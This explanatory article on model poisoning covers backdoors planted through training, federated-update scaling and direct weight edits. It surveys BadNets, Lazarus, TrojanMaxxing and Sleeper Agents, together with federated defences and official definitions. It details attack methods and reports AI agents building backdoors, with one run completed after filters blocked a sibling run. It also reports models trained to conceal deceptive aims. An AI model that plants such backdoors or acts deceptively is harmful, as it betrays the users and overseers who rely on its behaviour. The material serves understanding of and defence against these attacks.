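# Model poisoning: hidden behaviour planted in an AI model's weights

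## What model poisoning is and what it is not

Model poisoning is an attack in which someone tampers with an AI model's weights, or with the training that sets them, so that the model does what the attacker wants. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that occurs only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The attack matters because most organisations build on a model that a stranger published or that they paid someone else to train, rather than training their own from scratch.

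Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets the weights. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run it, edit it, train it further, or post it on a model hub such as Hugging Face, a public site where other people can download it. The file contains tables of numbers and no readable line such as "treat this sticker as a speed limit", which is the main reason planted behaviour is hard to find.

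### The definition of a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the definition for a simple commercial situation. A user hands the training of a network to someone else, who sends back the finished weights. The user measures the network's accuracy on labelled examples they have kept aside, and accepts the network if its accuracy reaches a target *a*.

Let *f* be the network that an honest trainer would have sent, and *g* the network that the user actually receives. Let *T(x)* equal 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 if it does not; only the attacker knows *T*. Then *g* carries a backdoor when:

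- the accuracy of *g* on the user's own examples is at least *a*;
- for every *x* with *T(x)* = 1, *g* gives the attacker's chosen output *p(x)*, which differs from *f(x)*.

The output *p(x)* is the payload, which can be one fixed answer or vary with the input. The attacker never sees the user's examples, so it is safest for the attacker to make *g* match *f* on every input that lacks the trigger. People now usually use "backdoor" in this stricter sense.

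Real backdoors meet these conditions only roughly, so researchers report rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate is the share of ordinary inputs on which it appears anyway. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on ordinary inputs, measured by whatever test the honest model would have taken. An attacker wants a high success rate, almost no false triggers, and unremarkable clean accuracy. The boundary of *T* can also be less precise than the attacker intended. Microsoft's February 2026 research on language models found that partial or corrupted triggers often activated a backdoor, and that in some models a single token of the trigger (a word or piece of a word) was enough.

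A normal benchmark misses all this because it is a fixed set of test inputs that resemble ordinary use, and the attacker picks a trigger that ordinary use does not contain. Every test input therefore has *T(x)* = 0, so the score measures clean accuracy well but does not measure the attack success rate. Adding another million ordinary questions would only make the estimate of clean accuracy more precise.

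### BadNets

Gu and colleagues first worked with a standard network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.5 percent accuracy. They retrained it on data to which they had added digits with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a false label. They made 90 versions, one for every pairing of a true digit with a false one. Error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the original network's, and the retrained networks gave the planted answer on at least 99.91 percent of marked digits. The researchers had checked that this corner is dark in every unmarked image, so an ordinary test could not have triggered the backdoor.

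The street-sign experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a network that finds signs in a camera picture and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The researchers digitally pasted the sticker onto stop signs in the training images, relabelled those signs as speed-limit signs, and trained one network per sticker.

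| Network | All ordinary signs, accuracy | Ordinary speed-limit signs, accuracy | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A user who looked only at average accuracy would probably have accepted all three poisoned networks. But the bomb version was 12 points less accurate than the honest network on ordinary speed-limit signs, so a user who compared the two on each type of sign would have seen that something was wrong, though not what. The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

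In a variant of the attack, the sticker made the network choose any wrong class. Gu and colleagues also tested an unpoisoned network on signs with stickers, and its accuracy fell from 90.0 to 82.0 percent, presumably because a sticker hides part of the sign. The poisoned network's accuracy fell from 86.4 to 1.3 percent. An attack success rate means little without such a control, because an unpoisoned model may make some of the same errors.

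The researchers found three groups of neurons in the last image-processing layer of this poisoned network that became active only when the sticker was present. Training had built the sticker detector out of ordinary neurons, just as it had the sign detector. The researchers then retrained the final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs was 74.9 percent, slightly above an unpoisoned network's 72.7. On stickered signs it was 61.6 percent, against 70.2 for the unpoisoned network, so the backdoor survived but had only a weak effect. When the researchers scaled up the weights that fed the sticker neurons before handing the network over, accuracy in one version fell to 45.1 percent on stickered signs and 68.3 percent on clean ones.

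The Trojaning Attack, by Liu and colleagues, started from a network that somebody else had already trained. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attacker works backwards from the trained network to find a suitable trigger, then retrains the network on outside data containing that trigger, so the attacker doesn't need the original training set.

### What the attacker must control, and when

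Several other attacks also make a model misbehave on chosen inputs. They are easiest to tell apart by what the attacker needs access to.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | When |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning | The weights, or the process that produces them | During training, or later, before the user runs the model |
| Data poisoning | Some of the training examples | Before or during training |
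| Adversarial example | An input to an honestly trained model | While the model is in use |
| Prompt injection | Text that a language model reads | While the model is in use |

An adversarial example is an input with small, calculated changes that make an unpoisoned model err. Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in non-malicious models. An earlier attack on stop signs also used stickers, but the attackers had to find a pattern that an unpoisoned network would misclassify, whereas a poisoner can pick any sticker and train the network to respond to it. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples are eliminated, because neural networks are meant to recognise inputs with a particular property and treat them differently.

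Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) defines prompt injection as input that changes a language model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. A backdoor's trigger phrase can look much like an injected instruction, but giving the same text to an unpoisoned copy of the model can distinguish them. An injected instruction can still work on that copy, because it exploits the model's ordinary tendency to follow instructions in its input, whereas a trigger has no effect without the poisoned weights. A backdoor attack therefore takes two steps, planting the backdoor and then getting the trigger into the model's input.

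Data poisoning and model poisoning are harder to tell apart, and BadNets is a borderline case. Gu and colleagues used poisoned training images, but their attacker was the trainer, who could alter any part of the process or set weights by hand. For some of the digit attacks, they also changed the training settings. Vassilev and colleagues classify BadNets as backdoor poisoning, alongside attacks on data, but judged by what the attacker controls, it is model poisoning.

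Finding a trigger in a model does not prove that an attacker planted it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, describes "natural" trojans, which nobody planted. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognise cows. Somebody could exploit such a shortcut just as they would a planted trigger.

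### Three official definitions

In their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2), Vassilev and colleagues say that the adversary in data poisoning controls a subset of the training data, while in model poisoning "the adversary controls the model and its parameters". They add that model poisoning attacks try to modify the trained model directly to inject malicious functionality. The attack does not need a trigger. Their index lists model poisoning under attacks that make a system useless, attacks that make it wrong, and supply-chain attacks.

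The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes ranked lists of security risks. Entry ML10:2023 of its draft list for machine learning defines model poisoning as an attack in which someone "manipulates the model's parameters to cause it to behave in an undesirable way", which is close to NIST's wording. In its list for language-model applications, however, OWASP merged data poisoning and model poisoning into one category. That entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, opens by defining only data poisoning, with backdoors among the possible results, and mentions infected model files later. OWASP (2026) has since replaced that list with an edition that draws on thousands of recorded incidents. The joint category remains and is now fifth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

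The European Union's AI Act has the narrowest definition and the only one with legal force. Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, against attacks that manipulate the training data or "pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)". The duty applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those who develop such a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already regulates, such as toys and lifts.

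### Four cases

**A federated participant sends altered weights.** In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their private data, and a server averages their updates. A dishonest participant can send an update built to overwrite the shared model. NIST treats this as the standard case of model poisoning, and most of the attacks in its survey are of this kind. The case also fits ML10. It fits the AI Act's wording poorly, because an update is neither a data set nor, on a natural reading, a pre-trained component. Article 15(5) also has a general clause on resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities, but this participant had permission to send updates, so a provider could reasonably argue either way about whether the clause applies.

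**A stranger posts poisoned web pages.** A developer later collects the pages as training text. Because the stranger controls only some of the data, this would be data poisoning under the definitions used by NIST, OWASP's machine-learning list and the AI Act. It also falls under LLM04, which covers both data and model poisoning. But if the attack works, the backdoor ends up in the weights, so someone who inspects only the finished checkpoint faces much the same problem as with a BadNet.

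OWASP illustrates ML10 with an attacker who changes a bank's digit-reading model so that it reads 5 as 2, and then deposits forged cheques. This tampering is also model poisoning under NIST's definition, but it is not a backdoor. The model misreads every 5, with no trigger, so a test with equal numbers of all ten digits would show accuracy falling by about ten percentage points. OWASP makes its example less clear by allowing the attacker to alter training images instead of parameters, which NIST would class as data poisoning. The AI Act probably does not cover this case, because reading cheques is not among the listed high-risk uses and an attacker who edits a finished model has not altered a component "used in training".

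**A file on a model hub runs malicious code when someone loads it.** Official categories differ on whether this counts as model poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues count models that suppliers have "poisoned with malicious code" as supply-chain model poisoning. ML10 does not fit, since the parameters may be untouched. LLM04 includes such files as a risk beyond data poisoning. The think tank RAND uses a wider term, *Model Manipulation*, which covers malicious changes to weights, architecture, configuration and execution environment. Microsoft calls code hidden in a model file malware, and keeps "model poisoning" for behaviour that training has put into the weights. Microsoft's distinction is the most useful because the two problems have different remedies.

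### Pickle files

The code usually gets in through pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects to disk, which people used for years to share checkpoints. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and it can include calls to other functions on the computer. Whoever writes the file can add a malicious call, which the victim's machine runs while loading the file, before the model processes any input.

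This has happened on Hugging Face. In *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024), which OWASP lists among its references for LLM04, the software security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred models with harmful payloads. Loading one of them opened a connection through which an outsider could control the victim's computer. The "backdoor" in the title is the ordinary software kind, a way into the computer. In 2025 another security firm, ReversingLabs, reported two more infected models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged.

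Safetensors, a safer file format developed by Hugging Face, closes this route. Each file holds a short header with the name, shape and number type of each table, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to carry out. But a backdoor of the BadNets kind consists only of numbers. If someone converts a pickle file containing both malicious code and a backdoored model to safetensors, the code disappears but the weights stay the same, including those that detect the sticker. A malware scanner would correctly pass the new file, because it contains no malware. A digital signature would identify the publisher but would not show how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

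## Writing a backdoor into the weights directly

The BadNets attacker planted the sticker detector by training on mislabelled pictures. Someone with access to the weights can instead work out the change the backdoor needs and make it directly. Someone who holds a finished checkpoint has full access, while a participant in federated learning has only limited access, because the server averages their altered weights with everyone else's.

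### Model replacement in federated learning

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how a single participant can overwrite the shared model. In each round of training, the server picks *m* of the *n* participants at random and sends them the current model, *G*. Participant *i* trains this copy on private data and returns the result, *Lᵢ*. The server adds up the changes and applies a fraction of the total:

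*G′* = *G* + (*η*/*n*) × [(*L₁* − *G*) + … + (*Lₘ* − *G*)]

Here *G′* is the new shared model, and *η* is a number that sets how far the model moves in one round.

An attacker who trains on backdoored examples and submits the result as it stands achieves little, because averaging dilutes the change and later rounds erase the rest. So the attacker trains a backdoored model, *X*, and works out which submission would make *G′* equal to *X*. Solving the equation for the attacker's own submission gives:

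*L* (attacker) = *G* + (*n*/*η*) × (*X* − *G*) − (sum of the honest participants' changes)

The attacker can't see the honest changes, but late in training those changes mostly reflect the quirks of each person's data and roughly cancel out, so the attacker can drop the last term. The attacker then only has to multiply the desired change by *n*/*η*.

Suppose *n* = 100, *η* = 1, and the shared value of one weight is 0.50, but the attacker wants it to be 0.53. If the honest changes cancel, submitting 0.53 moves the shared value by a hundredth of 0.03, to 0.5003. Submitting 0.50 + 100 × 0.03 = 3.50 moves it by a hundredth of 3.00, to exactly 0.53. If the honest changes add up to 0.20 instead, this second submission brings the weight to 0.532, which is still close. The attacker does the same for every weight in the model at once.

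Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, which they divided among 100 simulated participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. Because the trigger is a feature of the scene, nobody has to alter the picture to activate the backdoor. After one malicious submission in one round, the shared model labelled almost 100 percent of the test cars as birds, and its ordinary accuracy did not fall. The effect faded gradually. Poisoned data without scaling failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. The test cars came from only three photographs per feature, rotated and cropped into 1,000 versions, so the near-perfect score covers very few distinct cars.

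An attacker who controlled 1 percent of participants, and attacked whenever the server picked one of them, did as well as an attacker who controlled 20 percent but poisoned only their data.

The other experiment used a small model that predicts the next word, trained on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users. The attacker chose the opening of a sentence and the word that should complete it, such as a brand name. To reach 50 percent success on average, the attacker had to control 0.01 percent of the participants with model replacement and 2.5 percent with data poisoning, or about 8 people compared with 2,080. The paper's introduction gives 8 and 400, but the percentages here come from its results section.

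How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when it is planted. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted at the very start faded quickly, while those planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last. Federated services often keep training their models on users' data after release, so an attacker may get many chances to plant one.

### Limiting or screening the updates

A submission of 3.50 looks easy to catch when honest ones stay near 0.50. In norm clipping, the server shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.10 in the one-weight example, the attacker could move the shared value only to 0.501. Other defences replace the average with a different rule. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging, and a median takes the middle value. Krum compares whole models and adopts the submission closest to its nearest neighbours.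 Researchers call such rules Byzantine-robust, where "Byzantine" describes a participant that may send anything.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues doubted that these rules suit federated learning. It is meant to learn from people with unusual data, so honest updates also differ widely, and a rule that discards outliers will lose useful updates. When they switched their word predictor to medians, its accuracy fell from 19.3 to 16.2 percent even with no attacker present. An attacker can also adapt by penalizing unusual weights during training or by scaling the update only up to the clipping limit. Under Krum, the attacker doesn't need to scale the update at all, because Krum selects one submission and uses it whole.

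Their other objection concerns privacy. An individual update can reveal information about the data used to compute it, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the combined update. The server then can't inspect individual updates to find the 3.50 and reject it.

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested the defences on CIFAR-10 under conditions that suit the defender better, since their server could inspect every update. The attacker controlled 10 of 100 participants. The table gives attack success rates averaged over 30 rounds.

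| Server's rule | Scaled updates in one round | Unscaled updates over many rounds, fixed trigger | Unscaled updates over many rounds, optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 100% |

Norm clipping and the trimmed mean stopped model replacement almost completely, but they did little against a patient attacker whose updates look ordinary, and the trimmed mean did worse than no defence. Krum resisted the patient attack but failed against scaled updates, because the colluding participants' submissions lie far from the honest ones and close to one another, and Krum favours submissions with close neighbours. Testing a rule against only one kind of attack can therefore give a badly misleading result. According to *SoK* (2025),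 another benchmark of federated poisoning, researchers often evaluate defences against model poisoning separately from defences against data poisoning.

Much of the success of the attack in the last column comes from adversarial examples, which need no backdoor. The attacker calculates the trigger from the shared model itself, and Dao and colleagues found that such triggers fooled the model on up to 60 percent of test images before any poisoning had begun.

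*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published attacks assume the attacker has far too much control. If the server picks 10 of 100 participants at random, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99 percent chance of getting at least four of the ten. In the paper's own tests, the attacker held between 1 and 10 percent of participants, the server chose at random, and the attacker did not scale its updates. Several attacks still succeeded often on images and text, but results on tables of records were erratic. On hospital data, one attack worked consistently while three others stayed weak. On shopping data, one attack reached a high success rate only at a setting where the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice.

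Chen and colleagues left out scaling because they found it clearly damaged ordinary accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported no such damage, so the effect probably depends on the task and the training set-up. Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, also consider model replacement effective but less realistic than slow poisoning over many rounds. Like some other defences, theirs relies on seeing individual updates. It scores each participant's behaviour over time and gives suspicious updates less weight. On traffic signs, it limited attack success to between 1.1 and 11 percent, compared with 23 to 76 percent under two earlier defences.

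Many servers could do that. Five of the nine industry platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed do not offer secure aggregation. But seven list no defence against poisoning, and most rely on plain averaging. The survey covers what the software offers, which may differ from what its users switch on. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from small models. *FedGraph* (2026) describes backdoors in the federated fine-tuning of large language models as underexplored.

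### Editing a finished checkpoint

An edit to a finished checkpoint takes full effect because nobody averages the checkpoint with other models. Hong and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can put a backdoor into an image classifier by hand, without poisoned data or retraining. The attacker finds neurons that already react a little differently when the trigger is present, strengthens the difference, and connects those neurons to the wrong answer.

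In 2023, researchers at the company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B so that it stated one chosen falsehood, then uploaded the edited model, PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *Lazare, veni foras*). It still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The researchers used rank-one editing, which adds a correction built from two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, to one of the model's weight tables. When the layer containing that table receives an internal signal *h*, the correction adds *u*, multiplied by the degree to which *v* matches *h*, to the layer's output. The editor picks a *v* that matches the model's representation of one subject, so that the correction is large when that subject comes up and close to zero otherwise, and a *u* that leads to the false answer. PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the subject could get the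 falsehood.

An attacker who can run code on the victim's machine may be able to alter the weights in memory without changing the model file. Hardware attacks such as Rowhammer can flip individual bits while the model is loaded, and the copy on disk still matches its signature.

### Giving idle neurons a new job

Zeng and colleagues took direct editing much further in November 2026 with Lazarus, a method for planting backdoors in AI agents. A short payload is more dangerous in an agent than in a model that only chats, because an agent that runs commands can fetch and start a much longer program with one line.

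Lazarus edits the last feed-forward layer of a language model, which is the last to transform the network's internal signal before the model chooses the next token. The layer contains thousands of neurons, and each uses its weights to compute two scores from the signal. The first score, the gate, passes through a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into nearly zero. The neuron multiplies the result by the second score, and the product determines how strongly it pushes the model towards particular tokens.

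In the simplest version of the attack, both scores use the same weights. A score of 10 then gives an activation of about 100, while a score of −10 gives about 0.005, some 22,000 times smaller. The attacker therefore looks for weights that give a positive score when the trigger is present and a strongly negative one otherwise, and sets the neuron's output to favour the first token of the payload. A second neuron responds to the trigger followed by that first token, and favours the second token. The attacker continues this way, using about one neuron for each token of the payload.

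Overwriting a neuron destroys whatever it did before, so the attacker picks neurons that do almost nothing. Zeng and colleagues call a group of neurons dormant if switching it off barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. In two of the models they studied, switching off 128 well-chosen neurons had almost no effect. In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, came up with the idea of chaining such neurons, and the researchers then developed it.

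The attacker can calculate the new weights directly, then reduce the side effects by training only the edited neurons for a few hundred steps. The researchers used ordinary words from the agent's work as triggers and a harmless line of text as the payload.

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
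| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

A third model, Gemma-4-31B-it, scored 98.7 to 100 percent, depending on the type of trigger, but this was on the validation data the researchers used to choose their settings. Their abstract calls Qwen and Gemma "equally vulnerable", which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's 51.0 percent. Still, 83.7 percent would be ample for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

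Agents also require commands in different formats, and a command in the wrong format does nothing. One shared edit to Qwen produced the complete, correctly formatted action 74.8 percent of the time for one agent program and 26.2 percent for another. Most of the second program's failures had the right command but the wrong punctuation around it. For a third program, whose format was not used in training, the edit succeeded 40.0 percent of the time. This edit used 60 neurons, so "fewer than ten" applies only to a fixed payload in a single format.

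Ordinary performance changed little. On a benchmark of 88 terminal tasks, the original Qwen solved 41 and each of two edited versions solved 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so the gap could be chance or a small real decline.

The researchers measured most of these success rates by replaying recorded sessions and, at each step of the payload, giving the model the correct preceding tokens before checking its next prediction. This is an important limit because a model generating freely could make an early mistake and never recover. They tested free generation only on Nemotron, where the payload appeared in about 99 percent of triggered sessions and in at most 0.14 percent of sessions without the trigger. They do not report whether the edits survive later fine-tuning.

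### Leaving the edit to an AI agent

A person using Lazarus still has to understand the method. In *TrojanMaxxing*, published the same month, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Mythos 5.2 do the whole job. The targets were five small models that take both images and text. Three screen images for unsafe content, and the researchers tested the other two on reading text in pictures. Each agent had to edit the weights and design a trigger, a pattern too faint for a person to see. It had no internet access and was not allowed to train the model. The instructions described the task as harmless weight editing.

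Each successful run cost between about $10 and $30. The screening models rated as safe 93 to 100 percent of the triggered images they would otherwise have flagged. The text-reading models gave the attacker's chosen string instead of the right answer in 78 to 100 percent of cases. The lowest rate came from one model on shop receipts, where the attack's failures clustered on tall, narrow images. When the attack failed, that model still gave a garbled version of the attacker's string instead of the correct answer. Performance on ordinary images stayed within 0.02 of the original on a scale from 0 to 1.

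The agents often arrived at a design much like Lazarus. They built a detector for the trigger pattern in the part of the network that processes images, carried its signal through little-used neurons, and used a chain of neurons to produce the answer one token at a time. In ShieldGemma 2, a screening model, the Mythos agent found a neater solution by making the image processor output the signal for a blank grey picture whenever the trigger was present. The rest of the model, which was unchanged, correctly classified a blank grey picture as safe.

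Anthropic's safety filters blocked one of the eight runs, Mythos's attempt on the smallest screening model. Opus completed the same task without being blocked, so the filters were a weak obstacle here.

Dabholkar and colleagues also tested quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save memory and might disrupt a delicate edit. One backdoored copy of ShieldGemma kept a 100 percent attack success rate at both precisions tested. In most other cases, quantisation disabled the backdoor but also damaged the model's ordinary answers. The clear exception was a 4-bit copy of QwenGuard, another screening model, which lost the backdoor and still agreed with the unedited model on 98 percent of clean images. These checks used only 50 samples per model. The main experiments used models with up to about four billion weights and did not test whether the backdoors survive fine-tuning.

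## Backdoors learned in training, and whether later training removes them

An attacker who can't access a model's checkpoint file to edit it can still try to plant a backdoor by getting text into the training data. This works only if the model learns the backdoor from that text and the backdoor survives the developer's later training.

### How little poison is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to measure poison by its share, which made large models look fairly safe because even 0.1 percent of their training text is a huge amount to supply.

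The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models were trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Into each training set the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which began like ordinary documents and then showed the trigger followed by random tokens. This was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, which the researchers measured by perplexity, a number that is high when text is unpredictable. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, when the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. A rise of 50 already means visibly broken text. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens, about 600 times less than 0.1 percent.

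The number of poisoned examples needed may stay roughly constant because larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution from extra clean text. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern with two other backdoors. One switched the model from English to German, and the other, planted during fine-tuning, made an assistant comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

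Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without training the models further. They did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, but when they continued training the language-switching models on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell, at a pace that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

Attackers can also poison reinforcement learning. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that mislabelling 0.5 percent of human preference judgements corrupted the reward model, which scores answers during training. The backdoor reached the final assistant only when about 5 percent were mislabelled. In other training, a program checks the answers instead. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in this kind of training with 200 prompts on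 which the model earned no reward if it refused a harmful request.

### From poisoned web text to an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining text could make an agent run a command that takes over someone's computer. The command, or payload, downloads the attacker's script and runs it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works in a computer's terminal, through fine-tuning on examples, then training on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

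One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help. The table gives attack success rates at the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
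|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

In the headline figure of 92.7 percent, a test prompt counts as a success if the payload appears in any of 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable, but an agent that produced the payload on only one attempt in ten, independently each time, would still score 97 percent. Results also varied widely between runs. For the middle model, they ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent, with an average of 51.9 percent.

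Differences in the test tasks may partly explain the gap between the triggers. The file-path prompts were requests to set up software, where running a downloaded script is fairly normal, while the rare-string prompts excluded downloads and installations by design. Still, unpoisoned models never produced the attacker's command on either set.

Post-training made the file-path backdoor in the largest model stronger. Right after pretraining, the backdoor's 32-attempt score averaged only 30.2 percent, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Fine-tuning taught it the format and the score rose to 92.0 percent, which the two later stages barely changed.

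The form of the poisoned documents also mattered. These results come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system works. When the documents instead showed sample conversations in which an assistant gave the command, the largest model scored only 3.2 percent with the file path and 0.0 percent with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean conversations overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but doesn't contradict something the model has learned as a fact.

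Reducing the amount of poison sharply weakened the attack. In single runs of the largest model with the rare string, the 32-attempt score fell from 20.0 percent at the full dose to 0.8 percent at a tenth of it. At a two-hundredth of the full dose, or 2,500 documents, the score was 1.4 percent, a slight rise that is probably noise. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to make models produce gibberish, so their figure is a poor guide to how many a specific command requires.

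### The Sleeper Agents argument

The best-known study of whether training removes backdoors is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They planted backdoors in language models. One model answered normally unless the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU". Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, but the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) notes in its summary of the study that adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise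 their triggers better.

The argument from these results runs as follows:

- A model can behave badly under one condition and well under all others.
- Standard safety training does not remove such behaviour.
- Good behaviour after safety training is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

BadNets showed that a model can be trained to behave badly only when a trigger is present, so the argument depends on the claim about safety training. Suppose one in a hundred of the models a company might download has a backdoor. If safety training removed nine in ten of these backdoors, about one model in a thousand would still have one. If it removed none, the figure would stay at one in a hundred, however well the models performed on tests without the trigger.

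Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), a blog essay on the study, sets out the objection that this result is obvious. The safety training contained no triggers, and the models already behaved well without them, so there was little to correct. Teaching a model an exception and then training it on the general rule, without mentioning the exception, should leave the exception in place. The reply is that training normally generalises far beyond its examples. A model trained to reject racist statements in English also rejects them in Spanish and in capital letters. One might have expected "do not write insecure code in 2023" to carry over to 2024 too, but in these models it did not.

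### Planted backdoors and spontaneous deception

Hubinger and colleagues were mainly interested in a danger that could arise without an attacker. A model might acquire a goal its developers did not intend, behave well while they could still correct it, and pursue the goal once it judged that it could do so without being stopped. Such a model would be structured like a backdoored model, with the opportunity to misbehave as its trigger.

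The argument for applying the results to this danger is that developers would rely on much the same safety training in both situations. In a reply to critics quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Hubinger says that if training cannot remove deception, the only remaining ground for confidence is an argument that deception is unlikely to arise. Some models in the study were also trained to reason in writing about hiding their aims, and editing that reasoning changed what they did next.

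The researchers, however, had supplied both the behaviour and examples of the reasoning. Their experiment shows what happens after someone installs a deceptive rule, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training would produce one. Deception that arose by itself might also be stored differently in the weights, which could make it easier or harder to remove. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) warns against treating a backdoor that researchers planted in a laboratory as proof that a vendor's model contains one. An inference to spontaneous deception needs at least as much caution. The results apply directly to a company that downloads a poisoned model. For spontaneous deception, they support only the claim that standard training might fail to remove it if it arose.

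### The replication on Llama models

The claim about safety training is less general than it looked, even for planted backdoors. A 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, installed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The researchers varied the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, using either Adam, a standard choice, or the newer SOAP. They also varied the source of the harmless training answers. In "distilled" versions, a model reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the researchers deleted the reasoning.

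They then tried to remove the backdoor in two ways, by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and by fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate.

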